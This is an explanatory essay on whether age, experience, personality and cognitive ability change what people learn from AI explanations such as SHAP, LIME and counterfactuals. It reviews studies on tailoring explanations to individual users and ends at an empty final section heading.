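# How age, experience, cognitive ability, culture and mental health affect what people learn from AI explanations

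## What an AI explanation is and how learning from one is measured

An AI explanation is information for a user about why an AI system produced a particular output, or about how the system works in general. The field that designs and tests such explanations is called explainable AI (XAI). *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, traces the idea to the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, whose makers wanted them to state their own goals and strategies. Modern machine-learning models rarely contain readable rules, and their internal state can include millions of interacting variables, so most explanation methods give a simpler account of the model's behaviour after the fact, either overall or for a single decision.

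Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) argue in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* that reading an explanation can count as a kind of learning. What the user learns, if anything, may help them on the next case. How much they learn may depend on their age, experience, cognitive ability, culture or mental health, and researchers disagree about whether designers should fit explanations to these differences. Judging that dispute requires some knowledge of what explanations contain and what experimenters have counted as learning.

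### One refusal, explained three ways

A hypothetical loan applicant earns £30,000 a year and has a short credit history. The bank's model uses only these two facts. It gives the average applicant a 60% chance of approval but gives her 30%, and the bank turns her down.

A feature-importance explanation lists which parts of the input pushed the output, in which direction, and how strongly. It is usually a bar chart. Here, the chart would have a long bar against approval for her credit history and a shorter one for her income. SHAP and LIME are two widely used methods for computing the bars.

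SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), divides the difference between a model's average prediction and a particular prediction among the features. For example, a model's average prediction might be 60% and its prediction for one applicant 30%. Adding her credit history first lowers the prediction to 40%, and adding her income then lowers it to 30%, so credit history accounts for 20 points and income for 10. Adding income first lowers the prediction to 55%, and adding credit history then lowers it to 30%, so the split is 25 for credit history and 5 for income. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives credit history 22.5 points and income 7.5. Lundberg and Lee showed that only this way of dividing the difference meets three conditions: the shares add up to the model's actual output, a missing feature gets no share, and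 a feature's share never shrinks when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. With many features the number of possible orders becomes enormous, so in practice the software estimates the average.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which produces a similar chart by running many altered copies of the case through the model and recording the outputs. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies close to the real case and limiting how many features the sum can include. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They hold only for cases close to this applicant's, and the same model might treat income quite differently for somebody on £90,000. Ribeiro and colleagues also wrote that what counts as interpretable depends on the audience. A machine-learning practitioner may be able to read a small Bayesian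 network (a diagram of which probabilities depend on which), while a layperson may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. They offered this as a design consideration and did not test it.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. Everything else stays fixed, and ideally the change is as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, without requiring the bank to disclose how the model works inside. One refusal can have several counterfactuals. The applicant might also have got the loan on her present salary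 with four more years of credit history, but she can't gain those years quickly. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought a varied set of counterfactuals was often more helpful than the single nearest one.

The bank could also show her a similar past case, such as an earlier applicant with nearly the same income and credit history whom the model also turned down. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, built such explanations for a loan task by finding the three closest applicants in the model's training data, showing the AI's prediction for each, and highlighting the details that differed from the current application. Participants in the study behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, understood the idea of a similar example intuitively, but they had to make the comparisons themselves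 and were easily confused when the examples had received different predictions.

These explanations all describe the same refusal, but a reader could learn quite different things from them. The bar chart doesn't show the applicant what income would have been enough, and the counterfactual about income doesn't show her that her credit history counted for three times as much. The past case shows neither directly, so she would have to work out both herself.

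### How people build a picture of the system

A mental model is a person's idea of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) treat understanding as how closely that model matches the system's actual behaviour. In their theory, people without an explanation expect the AI to decide as they would, and people who see an explanation compare it with the one they would have given. They tested this by asking participants to predict which of two labels an image classifier had assigned to each of 89 photographs, 59 of which it had labelled wrongly. Some participants also saw saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that most influenced the classifier. The theory's predictions closely matched the pattern of participants' answers across images, with a rank correlation of 0.86. If the same holds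 for loans, two people with different ideas about who deserves credit could draw different conclusions from the same chart explaining a loan decision.

Users also learn from an AI's past decisions. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted an AI's decisions from five attributes, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. Many picked out the attributes with the longest bars in the explanation, recalled an earlier case with similar values, and guessed that the AI would make the same decision again. When the bars also showed whether each attribute counted for or against a label, the students roughly added them up in their heads. Some who saw bars without direction mistakenly looked for patterns in the bars alone and ignored the attribute values. Others stopped using the explanation and went back to relying on a few favourite attributes.

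A follow-up with 335 people online suggested that the two sources of learning reinforce each other. Participants who had practised with explanations generally predicted the AI better than those who had never had any, even after the researchers removed the explanations. But when Bin Rawshan and colleagues identified the strategy that best fitted each person's answers, 22% to 35% of the sessions with undirected bars, depending on the dataset, matched a strategy that ignores the bars.

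Psychologists who study learning from repeated cases have a measure of what there is to learn. Contingency is how far one event predicts another, and contingency learning is picking this up from experience. Suppose a loan officer has watched the bank's system handle 40 applicants, half with a short credit history and half with a long one. The system refused 16 of the 20 with a short history and 4 of the 20 with a long one. The standard index, ΔP (read "delta P"), is the probability of the outcome when the cue is present minus its probability when the cue is absent:

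ΔP = P(refusal given short history) − P(refusal given long history) = 16/20 − 4/20 = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60

The index runs from +1, where the outcome always follows the cue and never occurs without it, to −1, where the reverse is true. At zero, the cue doesn't help predict the outcome. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* sets out the same formula using a four-cell table. A learner has to keep track of all four cells, which here are refusals and approvals with the cue, and refusals and approvals without it. If the system had also refused 16 of the 20 applicants with a long history, ΔP would be zero, but an officer who remembered only the 16 refusals among applicants with a short history would still suspect a link between short histories and refusal.

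People can judge contingencies fairly accurately, according to research reviewed in *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions*, but they sometimes see a causal connection where there is none. ΔP was zero in all the experiments in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, yet participants consistently reported a positive relationship.

ΔP and a SHAP value measure different things, even when both concern credit history. The ΔP of 0.60 describes a pattern across 40 applicants, part of which could arise because people with short credit histories also tend to earn less. The SHAP value of 22.5 points is the contribution of credit history to the model's score for one applicant. To have a good mental model, a user needs to connect the two.

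### What studies measure

Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand a system. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with a statement, and explanations tend to raise it. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) ran an experiment with an AI that recommended settings for cooking eggs. Average agreement with a statement about understanding how the machine worked was 3.12, close to neutral, without an explanation and 3.70 with one. Actual understanding is how well people score on a test about the system or on predicting its outputs. Some studies measure both. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that recommend things to groups, used six test questions for actual understanding and two rated statements for perceived understanding.

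People can believe they understand an AI even when they can barely predict its decisions. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would sort wavy curves into two classes. A coloured band on each curve marked the stretch that supposedly drove the decision. The band was in exactly the right place for one group, while for the others only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. Participants did 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without it. People with the correct band predicted 69% of the decisions, compared with 52.5% for people with the least accurate band, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet 37% of that last group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group with correct explanations. Across all conditions, no rating had a correlation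 with test scores above 0.24.

Actual understanding includes both predicting what an AI will do and describing the rule it uses. In the group with correct explanations, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test rounds right. Only 12 of those 23 could name the AI's rule, which was whether the marked stretch held a peak or a valley. Putting an abstract pattern into words is hard, so some of the other 11 may have known more than they wrote. Still, scoring predictions and scoring written descriptions could rank the same people differently.

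Trust is separate from understanding, since a person may trust a system more after seeing an explanation without understanding the system any better. More trust is good only if the system is trustworthy. Some researchers measure trust by asking people how much they trust the AI, and others by counting how often people agree with it. Agreeing with the AI when it is wrong is called overreliance. Decision accuracy is how often the person's final decision, made with the AI's help, is correct.

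In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) paired people with an AI whose accuracy was similar to their own. The pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right. Bansal and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found that explanations improved team performance, but only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the human and the best team.

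In a hypothetical example, a loan officer decides whether to lend, and an explanation raises the share of AI recommendations the officer follows from 70% to 90%, whether the recommendations are right or wrong. If the AI is right in 8 cases out of 10, the officer's correct decisions rise from 6.2 to 7.4 on average, but overreliance also rises, from 1.4 wrong recommendations followed to 1.8. If the AI is right in only 5 cases out of 10, correct decisions stay at 5 and overreliance rises from 3.5 to 4.5. An experimenter who recorded only decision accuracy would conclude that the explanation helped with the first AI but not the second, although the officer understands the system no better in either case.

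Ratings of how easy an explanation is to understand are also an unreliable guide to good decisions. Cau and Spano had 288 people decide on eight loan applications each, with an AI that was right on five of them. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature-importance charts. Cau and Spano had predicted an advantage for the charts, but their planned comparison found none. In an exploratory analysis, counterfactuals were associated with more accurate decisions. That result needs repeating before anyone builds on it, but a designer who relied on the ratings alone would have rejected the counterfactuals.

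The warning in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) applies to prediction tests as well as ratings. Predicting an AI's outputs is a proxy task, a stand-in for the real job of deciding well with the AI's help, and people can be good at one but not the other. So if older users, say, rate an explanation as less clear, they may not have learned less from it, and if they did learn less, they may not decide worse.

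### When a difference between people is a reason to tailor

Tailoring means giving people different explanations based on their characteristics. To tell whether a group with low scores needs its own explanation, researchers have to compare how different groups do with different explanations, which many studies never do. The table gives three invented outcomes of an experiment in which each novice or expert sees one of two explanations of a loan system: version A, a short list of reasons, or version B, a full chart with numbers. The figures are the percentages of the system's decisions that people predict correctly.

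| Invented outcome | Novices, version A | Novices, version B | Experts, version A | Experts, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts score higher throughout | 55 | 65 | 70 | 80 |
| Experts gain more from B | 55 | 57 | 70 | 85 |
| Crossover | 65 | 55 | 70 | 80 |

In the first row, experts score 15 points higher than novices with either version. This is called a main effect of experience. The novices may well need more help, but both groups score 10 points higher with version B, so the designer should give everyone version B.

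In the second row, experience is a moderator, which is a characteristic of people that changes how much, or in which direction, an explanation affects their learning. Experts score 15 points higher with version B than with version A, and novices score only 2 points higher, so B is the better choice for both groups. A designer might still consider tailoring, because B could take much longer to read or a version C could help novices more.

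The groups need different versions only in the crossover, where novices do best with A and experts with B. With equal numbers of novices and experts, the average is 67.5% if everyone gets the same version, whether A or B, and 72.5% if each group gets the version that works best for it.

Even that five-point gain depends on the mix of users and on the designer knowing which group each person belongs to. If nine users in ten were experts, giving everyone B would average 77.5%, and tailoring would add only one point. If the groups were equal in size but the bank's questionnaire put a quarter of each in the wrong group, each misplaced person would lose 10 points, which would halve the gain from tailoring.

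To detect moderation, researchers have to give both versions to both kinds of people and compare the gains. A significant benefit of version B for experts but not for novices doesn't show moderation, because the novice group may have been smaller or more varied. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compares gains between groups, but it tests an explanation against none rather than against another explanation. Its 128 participants rated charts about AI models with and without an explanation written by a language model. The 47 people with a master's degree or higher and the 81 with less education gained about equally in perceived understanding, so education did not noticeably moderate that benefit. The result leaves open whether education would moderate gains on a test.

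A wide spread of scores is not evidence for tailoring explanations either. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people who all saw fully correct explanations split into a group that predicted the AI well and a group that stayed near chance. Differences between the people, or in how they approached the task, had a large effect. But nobody saw the same information in another form, so we can't tell whether a different explanation would have helped the group near chance.

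## The view that explanations should be fitted to the person

Researchers hold three main views on whether people should get different explanations. Some think designers should fit explanations to a person's lasting characteristics, such as abilities and personality. Others think people are similar enough for one good explanation to suit almost everyone. A third group would adapt explanations only to how much people already know.

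Cristina Conati, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, has spent years developing the case for fitting explanations to the person. Conati, Verbert and colleagues, in *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, argue that the explanation that works best may vary from one person to another, and that a single person's needs may change over time. Their argument runs as follows:

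1. People differ in how they process information.
2. These differences change what an explanation does for them.
3. A system can measure the differences, or infer them while people use it.
4. The system should therefore vary its explanations to suit the person.

They present this as a research programme and write that the relevant characteristics are "still largely unknown".

Researchers can easily measure people's characteristics with tests and questionnaires in a laboratory, but a bank can't ask every loan applicant to take a reading test. Conati and colleagues have therefore tried to infer characteristics from behaviour. In preliminary work, they could tell stronger from weaker readers with 68% accuracy after 30 seconds of eye tracking. They could also classify conscientiousness with 85% accuracy from a log of people's actions, after about two minutes of a task that usually lasts over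 15. These figures are promising, but 68% accuracy puts about a third of people in the wrong group, which would remove most of the gain from tailoring in the invented example of a crossover between novices and experts.

Designers could avoid measuring users by letting them choose their own explanations. Conati and colleagues object that people often don't want to customise software or don't know how. They cite an experiment in which people's preference for pictures or text did not match the format that worked better. They want the system to help users choose but leave the final decision to them. But if preferences are a poor guide to what works, studies of which explanations people prefer can't show that tailoring would improve understanding.

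### The idea's origin in education

In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach complained that applied psychology had split into two camps. Experimenters looked for the method with the best average result, while testers measured differences between people and took the method as given. He wanted psychologists to look for what they now call aptitude-treatment interactions, in which the best method (the treatment) depends on a characteristic of the learner (the aptitude). He doubted that general intelligence tests were the right tool for assigning pupils to different courses, because a test that predicts who will do well under every method doesn't help a teacher choose between methods.

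In one of Cronbach's examples, Wolfgang Böhm showed some groups in Vienna a sound film about a boy and a toy elephant at the zoo and gave others the soundtrack as a text. Average comprehension was about the same. But scores on a general mental test correlated at 0.77 with learning from the film and only 0.30 with learning from the text. If comprehension scores were about equally spread in both groups, people with high test scores learned more from the film and people with low scores learned more from the text. An experimenter who compared only the averages would have concluded that the format made no difference.

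Cronbach and Richard Snow later reviewed the research and concluded that such interactions clearly existed. By 1975, however, Cronbach had become pessimistic about how long findings in psychology last, and wrote that "generalizations decay".

The same reasoning applies to AI explanations if people process them in different ways, and people do differ in the explanations they write. In *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2023) asked 62 people to explain, as if to a very young child, why labels such as "zebra" or "sofa" fitted photographs. Eye tracking showed that 47 explored the images widely, while 15 looked at them in a more focused way. The explorers used more visual words, such as "stripes", and the focused group used more words close in meaning to the label, such as "chair" for a sofa.

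In Qi and colleagues' study, two computer-vision experts rated the visual explanations as better for teaching someone who didn't know the category. The conceptual explanations worked better for 124 people who already knew the categories and had to guess the label without seeing the picture. This suggests that different explanations suit different readers, although no real novices took part, and the readers differed in knowledge, not ability or personality. The study also didn't test whether people learn best from explanations in their own style. Yang and colleagues' theory that people compare an AI's explanation with the one they would have given offers some reason to expect that they do.

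### A tutoring system that explains its hints

The most direct test of the argument's second step used a program that teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems. In these problems, as in a sudoku, every variable needs a value that breaks none of the rules. The program tracks how students use its tools, and when a student behaves like earlier students who learned little, it gives a hint, such as to use the reset button less often.

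Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, gave one group of students a button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?" It led to six pages of text and graphics about why the program had chosen the hint and how it had calculated the student's scores. A control group got hints without explanations. All the students took tests of eleven characteristics:

- reading proficiency, perceptual speed and visual working memory (the capacity to hold and manipulate visual information for a short time)
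- need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking
- the "Big Five" personality traits of agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness
- two kinds of curiosity.

Explanations made no clear difference to learning on average. Students took a test before and after the session. Those who opened the explanations closed 49% of the gap between their first score and full marks, compared with 45% for the control group. But the effect depended on conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and diligent. Explanations tended to increase learning for less conscientious students and reduce it for more conscientious ones. Conati and colleagues suggest that conscientious students follow hints anyway, while others need a reason to follow them.

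The evidence for this crossover, which would justify treating people differently, is weak. Of the 72 students, 25 never received a hint because the program judged that they didn't need one, and six more had the button but never pressed it. That left 24 students with explanations and 17 without. Excluding the six could have biased the comparison, because the control group still included any students who would have ignored the button. Conati and colleagues also tested eleven characteristics separately without correcting for the number tested. Even if none of them mattered, independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 43% chance of producing at least one apparent effect.

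The tests also measured how well the students had learned the algorithm, not how well they understood the AI that chose the hints. Students who were given explanations trusted the hints more and found them more helpful, but they were not significantly more likely to agree that they understood why they had received the hints.

Strong readers found the hints less confusing with explanations than without, while weak readers found them more confusing, which is plausible given how much text the explanations contained. Confusion was self-rated, and the result was one of 99 combinations of characteristics and ratings, though the statistical evidence for it was stronger than for conscientiousness. Conati and colleagues propose giving weak readers less text and more graphics. But they compared one explanation with none, so the result can inform whether to show weak readers this explanation, but not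 which other explanation would help them.

A later experiment, which measured agreement with the AI instead, found no effect of conscientiousness. Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The Drawback of Insight*, showed 224 people blurred photographs with labels from a simulated AI. Some participants saw only the label, some also saw an empty reason ("because it looks like a trophy"), and some also saw a real reason, such as the object's colour and shape. People high in neuroticism (the tendency to experience unpleasant emotions) and people less comfortable with technology agreed with the AI more when it gave no reason. Pias and colleagues conclude that designers should not give these users explanations. But agreeing with the AI more doesn't mean understanding it better, and it isn't always good, because the AI mislabelled 12 of the 60 images. People who agreed with it less may have been catching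 more of its mistakes.

### Explanations of music recommendations

Researchers have also looked for personal characteristics that change the effect of explanations in recommender systems, where a poor explanation does the user little harm. In *To Explain or not to Explain* (2019), Millecamp, Htun and colleagues had 71 Spotify users make two playlists, one with a recommender that explained its suggestions and one with a recommender that didn't. The explanations were charts comparing songs with the user's chosen settings for tempo, danceability and four other attributes. The researchers also measured participants' need for cognition, visual working memory, musical sophistication, ability to read charts, and sense of control over events in their lives.

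Only need for cognition changed the effect of the explanations, and only on people's confidence in their finished playlists. Musical sophistication and chart-reading ability were related to how people used the recommender, but these were main effects, which give no reason to tailor explanations. Conati and colleagues report that the effect of need for cognition disappeared in a follow-up study where the explanations were always visible instead of behind a button. Openness and musical sophistication mattered in that study instead, for other ratings. Tailoring explanations to need for cognition, based on the first study, would therefore have needed rethinking when the layout changed.

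Kouki, Schaffer and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized Explanations for Hybrid Recommender Systems*, compared explanations with one another, which is closer to what a designer needs to know when deciding whether to tailor them. They recommended an artist to each of 198 users of the music site last.fm, gave up to seven reasons for the recommendation, and asked how persuasive each reason was. Some reasons were based on similar artists in the user's profile, and others on a friend's taste or the artist's popularity. Those based on similar artists were generally the most persuasive.

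Personality made some difference. Calm people were more receptive to popularity as a reason, and anxious people were more receptive to being told that listeners of an artist in their profile also liked the recommended one. Conati and colleagues cite this study as linking neuroticism to explanations based on friends, but the effects it reports concern popularity and similar artists. The analysis was exploratory and tested 70 combinations of personality and explanation, with a correction that accepts that about one in ten of the reported effects may be false. The perceived accuracy of the recommendation had about twice as large an effect as any personality trait.

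Personality also predicted how many reasons people wanted to see, but Kouki and colleagues thought tailoring the number might be unnecessary, since three or four would probably suit most people. Their extended analysis, *Generating and Understanding Personalized Explanations in Hybrid Recommender Systems*, also found that experienced and novice users of the site had different preferences. None of these results concerns understanding, and someone can be persuaded to try an artist without learning anything about how the recommender works.

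### Six explanations of the same decision

The largest of these studies asked whether explanations that theorists regard as naturally human-friendly really suit everyone. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, analysed rankings from 698 people, collected in 2022. Each participant read one of six scenarios, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of the AI's decision. The explanations varied in contrast (what they compared the case with) and selectivity (how many of the reasons they included):

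- a complete list of the factors, with no comparison
- a counterfactual
- a contrast with someone who got the opposite outcome
- a contrast with the user's own past, when the outcome was different
- a brief comparison with someone who got the same outcome
- a thorough comparison with someone who got the same outcome.

Overall, participants ranked the complete explanation highest for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness, trust and general preference. But after a refused loan, people preferred the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, the contrast with the driver's usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation.

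Cognitive style had much less influence. Ahn and Alikhani measured five decision-making styles, including rational and avoidant, and estimated how each was linked to people's judgements. Most of the links were indirect. For example, people with a more avoidant style felt slightly less able to make sense of the decision (a standardised coefficient of −0.11), and that feeling was weakly related to how understandable they found the counterfactual (−0.09). Multiplying the two coefficients shows that a difference of one standard deviation in avoidance would go with a difference of about 0.01 standard deviations in the judgement. These results support fitting explanations to the decision more than to the person. A bank can explain loan refusals differently from other decisions without knowing an applicant's thinking style.

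Participants' written comments offer more support for individual differences. Seventeen people said they liked being compared with typical or similar people. As a group, they ranked the thorough comparison first, although the full sample rated it poorly for trust and usefulness. Fourteen others disliked comparisons with other people and ranked the counterfactual first. These groups are small, and people were explaining rankings they had just made, so some agreement between their comments and rankings is unsurprising.

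Ahn and Alikhani recommend tailoring explanations to cognitive traits and context, and letting users choose between simple and detailed versions. They acknowledge that they measured only perceptions, and they say future studies should add objective measures such as task accuracy. Their rankings can't show whether people who prefer a counterfactual also learn more from it.

### From finding moderators to writing for them

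Researchers first looked for traits that change how explanations affect people, and have since begun designing explanations for those traits. *Knowing me, knowing you* explored how to design explanations of music recommendations for people who differ in need for cognition, musical sophistication and openness. Conati's group built new explanations for students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness, and tested them in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024).

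Generative AI has also made it much easier to produce many versions of an explanation. Alves, Jannach and colleagues used it to write music explanations in the language typical of different personality traits. Participants tended to prefer some of these styles, including the one typical of people low in neuroticism. If most people prefer that style whatever their own personality, a designer could give it to everyone.

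## The view that most people can share one explanation

If most people learn about equally well from the same explanation, designers can stop sorting them by personality and focus on making that explanation good. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) argue for something close to this in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, and wonder in the subtitle whether personalisation is a "rabbit hole". They accept that data scientists, regulators and members of the public may need different explanations, but suggest that members of the public are more alike than different. They also suspect that researchers study age, gender and personality partly because the data are easy to get.

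### An AI that flags toxic comments

Their evidence comes from an online experiment with 149 people aged 18 to 67, all fluent in English. Each participant imagined working for a social media platform whose new AI labelled comments as toxic or non-toxic. They had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as they could, and everyone saw the comments in the same order.

Each comment came with a LIME explanation, which highlighted the ten words that most influenced the label and showed their weights in a bar chart. In one comment, the writer complained that people could no longer use the word "bastard". That word had a weight of 0.83 towards "toxic", while the next most important word, "perfectly", had a weight of 0.03. Participants could correct the AI's label, change the weight of a word, or add words the AI had missed.

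Afterwards, participants took a 12-question test worth 15 points. Some questions covered how the AI made predictions, what the weights meant, and which label certain words would lead to, and others covered the interface. Participants also rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered eight questions about trust. Nimmo and colleagues then looked at age, gender, self-rated experience with AI and the Big Five personality traits. They used regression, which estimates how well each characteristic predicts a score when the others stay the same.

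These characteristics predicted very little. None was clearly linked to how much people engaged in finding the AI's mistakes. People high in openness trusted the AI slightly less, but personality as a whole did not reliably predict trust. Age was clearly linked to perceived understanding only when the model included all eight characteristics. Only age and openness predicted actual understanding.

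Each extra year of age was associated with a score 0.065 points lower. The model predicts a score of about 12 out of 15 for a typical 25-year-old and about 10 for a typical 55-year-old, though the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.1 points.

A gap of 2 points would matter to a designer, but age doesn't predict any one person's score well. Age, gender and experience together explained less than 6% of the variation in scores. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen 55-year-old would score higher than a randomly chosen 25-year-old about three times in ten. If a bank gave a simpler explanation only to people over 50, many of them wouldn't need it, and many younger people who needed it wouldn't get it.

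The experiment doesn't show why older people scored lower. They may have found the AI harder to learn about. The test also covered the interface, so they may instead have scored lower because they had less practice with similar interfaces.

### Openness and other personality traits

Adding the personality traits to the model raised the share of variation it explained to 11% and reduced the age effect slightly, to 0.055 points a year. Each extra point of openness on a seven-point scale was associated with a test score about half a point lower. This is surprising, because open people are generally thought to be curious and receptive to new ideas.

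Nimmo and colleagues suspect a measurement problem, because their ten-item personality questionnaire had only two items for each trait and is known to be weakest for openness. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) developed a scale of critical thinking in AI use and found that more open people scored higher on it (a correlation of 0.21). Thinking critically about AI isn't the same as passing a test on a particular classifier, so both results could be right. But two questionnaire items are too weak a basis for designers to write simpler explanations for open-minded people.

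Short questionnaires can also hide real effects, because random error in a trait score weakens its correlation with other measures. If half the variation in a trait score were random error, a true correlation of 0.30 with a perfectly measured outcome would appear as about 0.21. This could explain some of the null results for personality.

More conscientious people also had slightly lower test scores (a correlation of −0.20), but the link was no longer statistically clear once the model included age and the other traits. Older participants tended to be more conscientious, so part of the apparent effect of personality may have been an effect of age, which researchers can easily miss if they test one trait at a time without accounting for age.

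Perceived and actual understanding had almost no correlation (0.014). People who said they understood the AI did no better on the test than people who said they didn't. The self-rating was crude because it used a single question, but the result suggests that asking people whether they understand is a poor way to find those who need help. Perceived understanding was more closely related to trust, with a correlation of 0.20.

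### A second experiment with better measures

Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, aimed to check these findings with more careful measurements. Their final sample also had 149 people, but the participants, task and kind of explanation were all different.

Participants predicted whether eight people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as education, occupation and hours worked. They first did this without help, then judged the same eight people again after seeing an AI's prediction and a SHAP chart. They weren't told that the people were the same. Khadar and colleagues could therefore compare each participant's answers and confidence before and after seeing the AI's output.

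The researchers replaced the ten-item personality questionnaire with a 44-item one. They also tested participants' knowledge of AI with ten questions on topics such as how to divide data for training and testing a model. Participants then rated their own knowledge and estimated how many hours they had spent on machine-learning tasks.

Khadar and colleagues measured how often people changed their answers, how their confidence and trust changed, how confident they were in the AI, and how often they relied on it inappropriately. Inappropriate reliance meant either switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one or keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right. The study did not test understanding. People changed about a third of their answers. Some changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people can judge the same case differently on a second look and no group repeated the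 task without AI help.

In standard linear models, demographics, experience and personality again had no clear effects when analysed separately, apart from a borderline effect of gender on trust. When Khadar and colleagues combined them, people who knew more about AI had slightly more confidence in it, by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 6 for each extra correct answer on the knowledge test. Because the questionnaire was much longer, measurement error is a less convincing explanation for the null results on personality, at least for trust, confidence and reliance.

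Nimmo and colleagues found an age effect in scores on a test of understanding. Khadar and colleagues did not find this effect, but they gave no such test, so their result is not a failed replication.

Healthcare research provides little evidence to weigh against these results. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found only four papers that assessed personal traits. One found that traits had no significant influence on how people judged the explanations' power. Another found that people who are easily satisfied were more satisfied with the explanations.

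### Effects that appeared only in flexible models

A linear model assumes that each extra point of a trait changes the outcome by the same amount. If people with middling conscientiousness are more confident than people at either extreme, the best-fitting straight line could be flat, which would hide the relationship. Khadar and colleagues therefore tried generalised additive models, which can fit curves.

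Several effects now appeared. As conscientiousness increased, the change in people's confidence rose sharply, then dipped, then rose slightly. Khadar and colleagues suggest that careless people were openly unsure and very careful people were too cautious to report high confidence. This could explain the first rise and the dip, but not the second rise. They also found interactions. For example, the link between neuroticism and change in trust depended on how many hours people had spent on machine learning.

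These results are useful as hypotheses, but there is good reason to wait for a replication. A flexible curve fitted to 149 people will partly follow chance variation, which will be different in a new sample. One of the interactions, between openness and hours of experience, was about as flexible as a curve with seven or eight adjustable parameters.

With 70 terms in the final models, 14 for each of five outcomes, chance alone would produce three or four significant results on average at the usual 5% threshold. The models produced 12, so some may well be real. But none would remain significant after a standard correction for all 70 tests that keeps the expected share of false findings to 5%. Correcting for each outcome separately would leave four of the five effects on trust significant.

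Some of the results also depended heavily on the choice of model. Education had no visible effect on change in trust in the combined linear model (p = 0.47), but it did in the flexible model (p = 0.03), even though that model also fitted education with a straight line. AI knowledge was linked to less inappropriate reliance when Khadar and colleagues analysed experience separately, but the link disappeared (p = 0.90) when they added the other characteristics.

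Almost all these effects of personality were on trust and confidence. The flexible models explained about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in those ratings, but essentially none of the variation in how often people changed their answers or relied on the AI inappropriately.

Khadar and colleagues blame measurement for the confusing state of the field and want researchers to follow people over time and log what they do. They also point out that personal characteristics have mattered more in studies of tutoring and music than in studies of decisions. That might be a real difference between settings, but the tutoring and music studies were also small and tested many combinations of traits and outcomes.

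### One explanation can't reveal who needs another

Neither study can show whether different people need different explanations, because each used only one kind. Everyone in the first saw LIME word weights, and everyone in the second saw SHAP charts. Nimmo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Suppose conscientious and careless people both predict 65% of an AI's decisions correctly when they see word weights, but with a counterfactual explanation the conscientious people reach 80% and the careless people drop to 55%. The conscientious people would then need the counterfactual and the careless people the word weights. A study that tested only word weights would find no effect of conscientiousness and might wrongly conclude that everyone can share one explanation.

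The age effect doesn't show whether most people can share one explanation either, because older people might score 2 points lower with every kind of explanation, or they might do as well as younger people with a better one. Nimmo and colleagues write that taking age into account could help people understand AI systems, but that nobody yet knows what a design for older users should look like.

Still, the null results are some evidence against strong interactions. A characteristic that greatly changes how people learn from explanations will usually affect their scores with any given explanation, unless the groups happen to score the same with that one. In Böhm's experiment in Vienna, mental test scores predicted learning from both the film and the text, and a researcher with 149 participants and only one of the formats would almost certainly have noticed the connection. The two studies make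 it less likely that personality has effects that large, but they can't rule out smaller ones.

These studies also provide little evidence about groups they barely sampled. Participants in the first study rated their AI experience from 0 to 10, but nobody gave a rating above 6 and 95% were between 1 and 4. Khadar and colleagues instead excluded people who know little about AI, who might most need a different explanation. They invited only people who got at least half of the AI knowledge questions right, and 149 of the 252 people who took the first survey passed and completed the main task.

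Selecting people in this way also makes interactions harder to detect. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, from MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, notes that selecting participants on one variable narrows the range of any interaction that involves it. Neither study measured reading ability, working memory or need for cognition, which other researchers have tested with mixed results.

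### Why interactions need large samples

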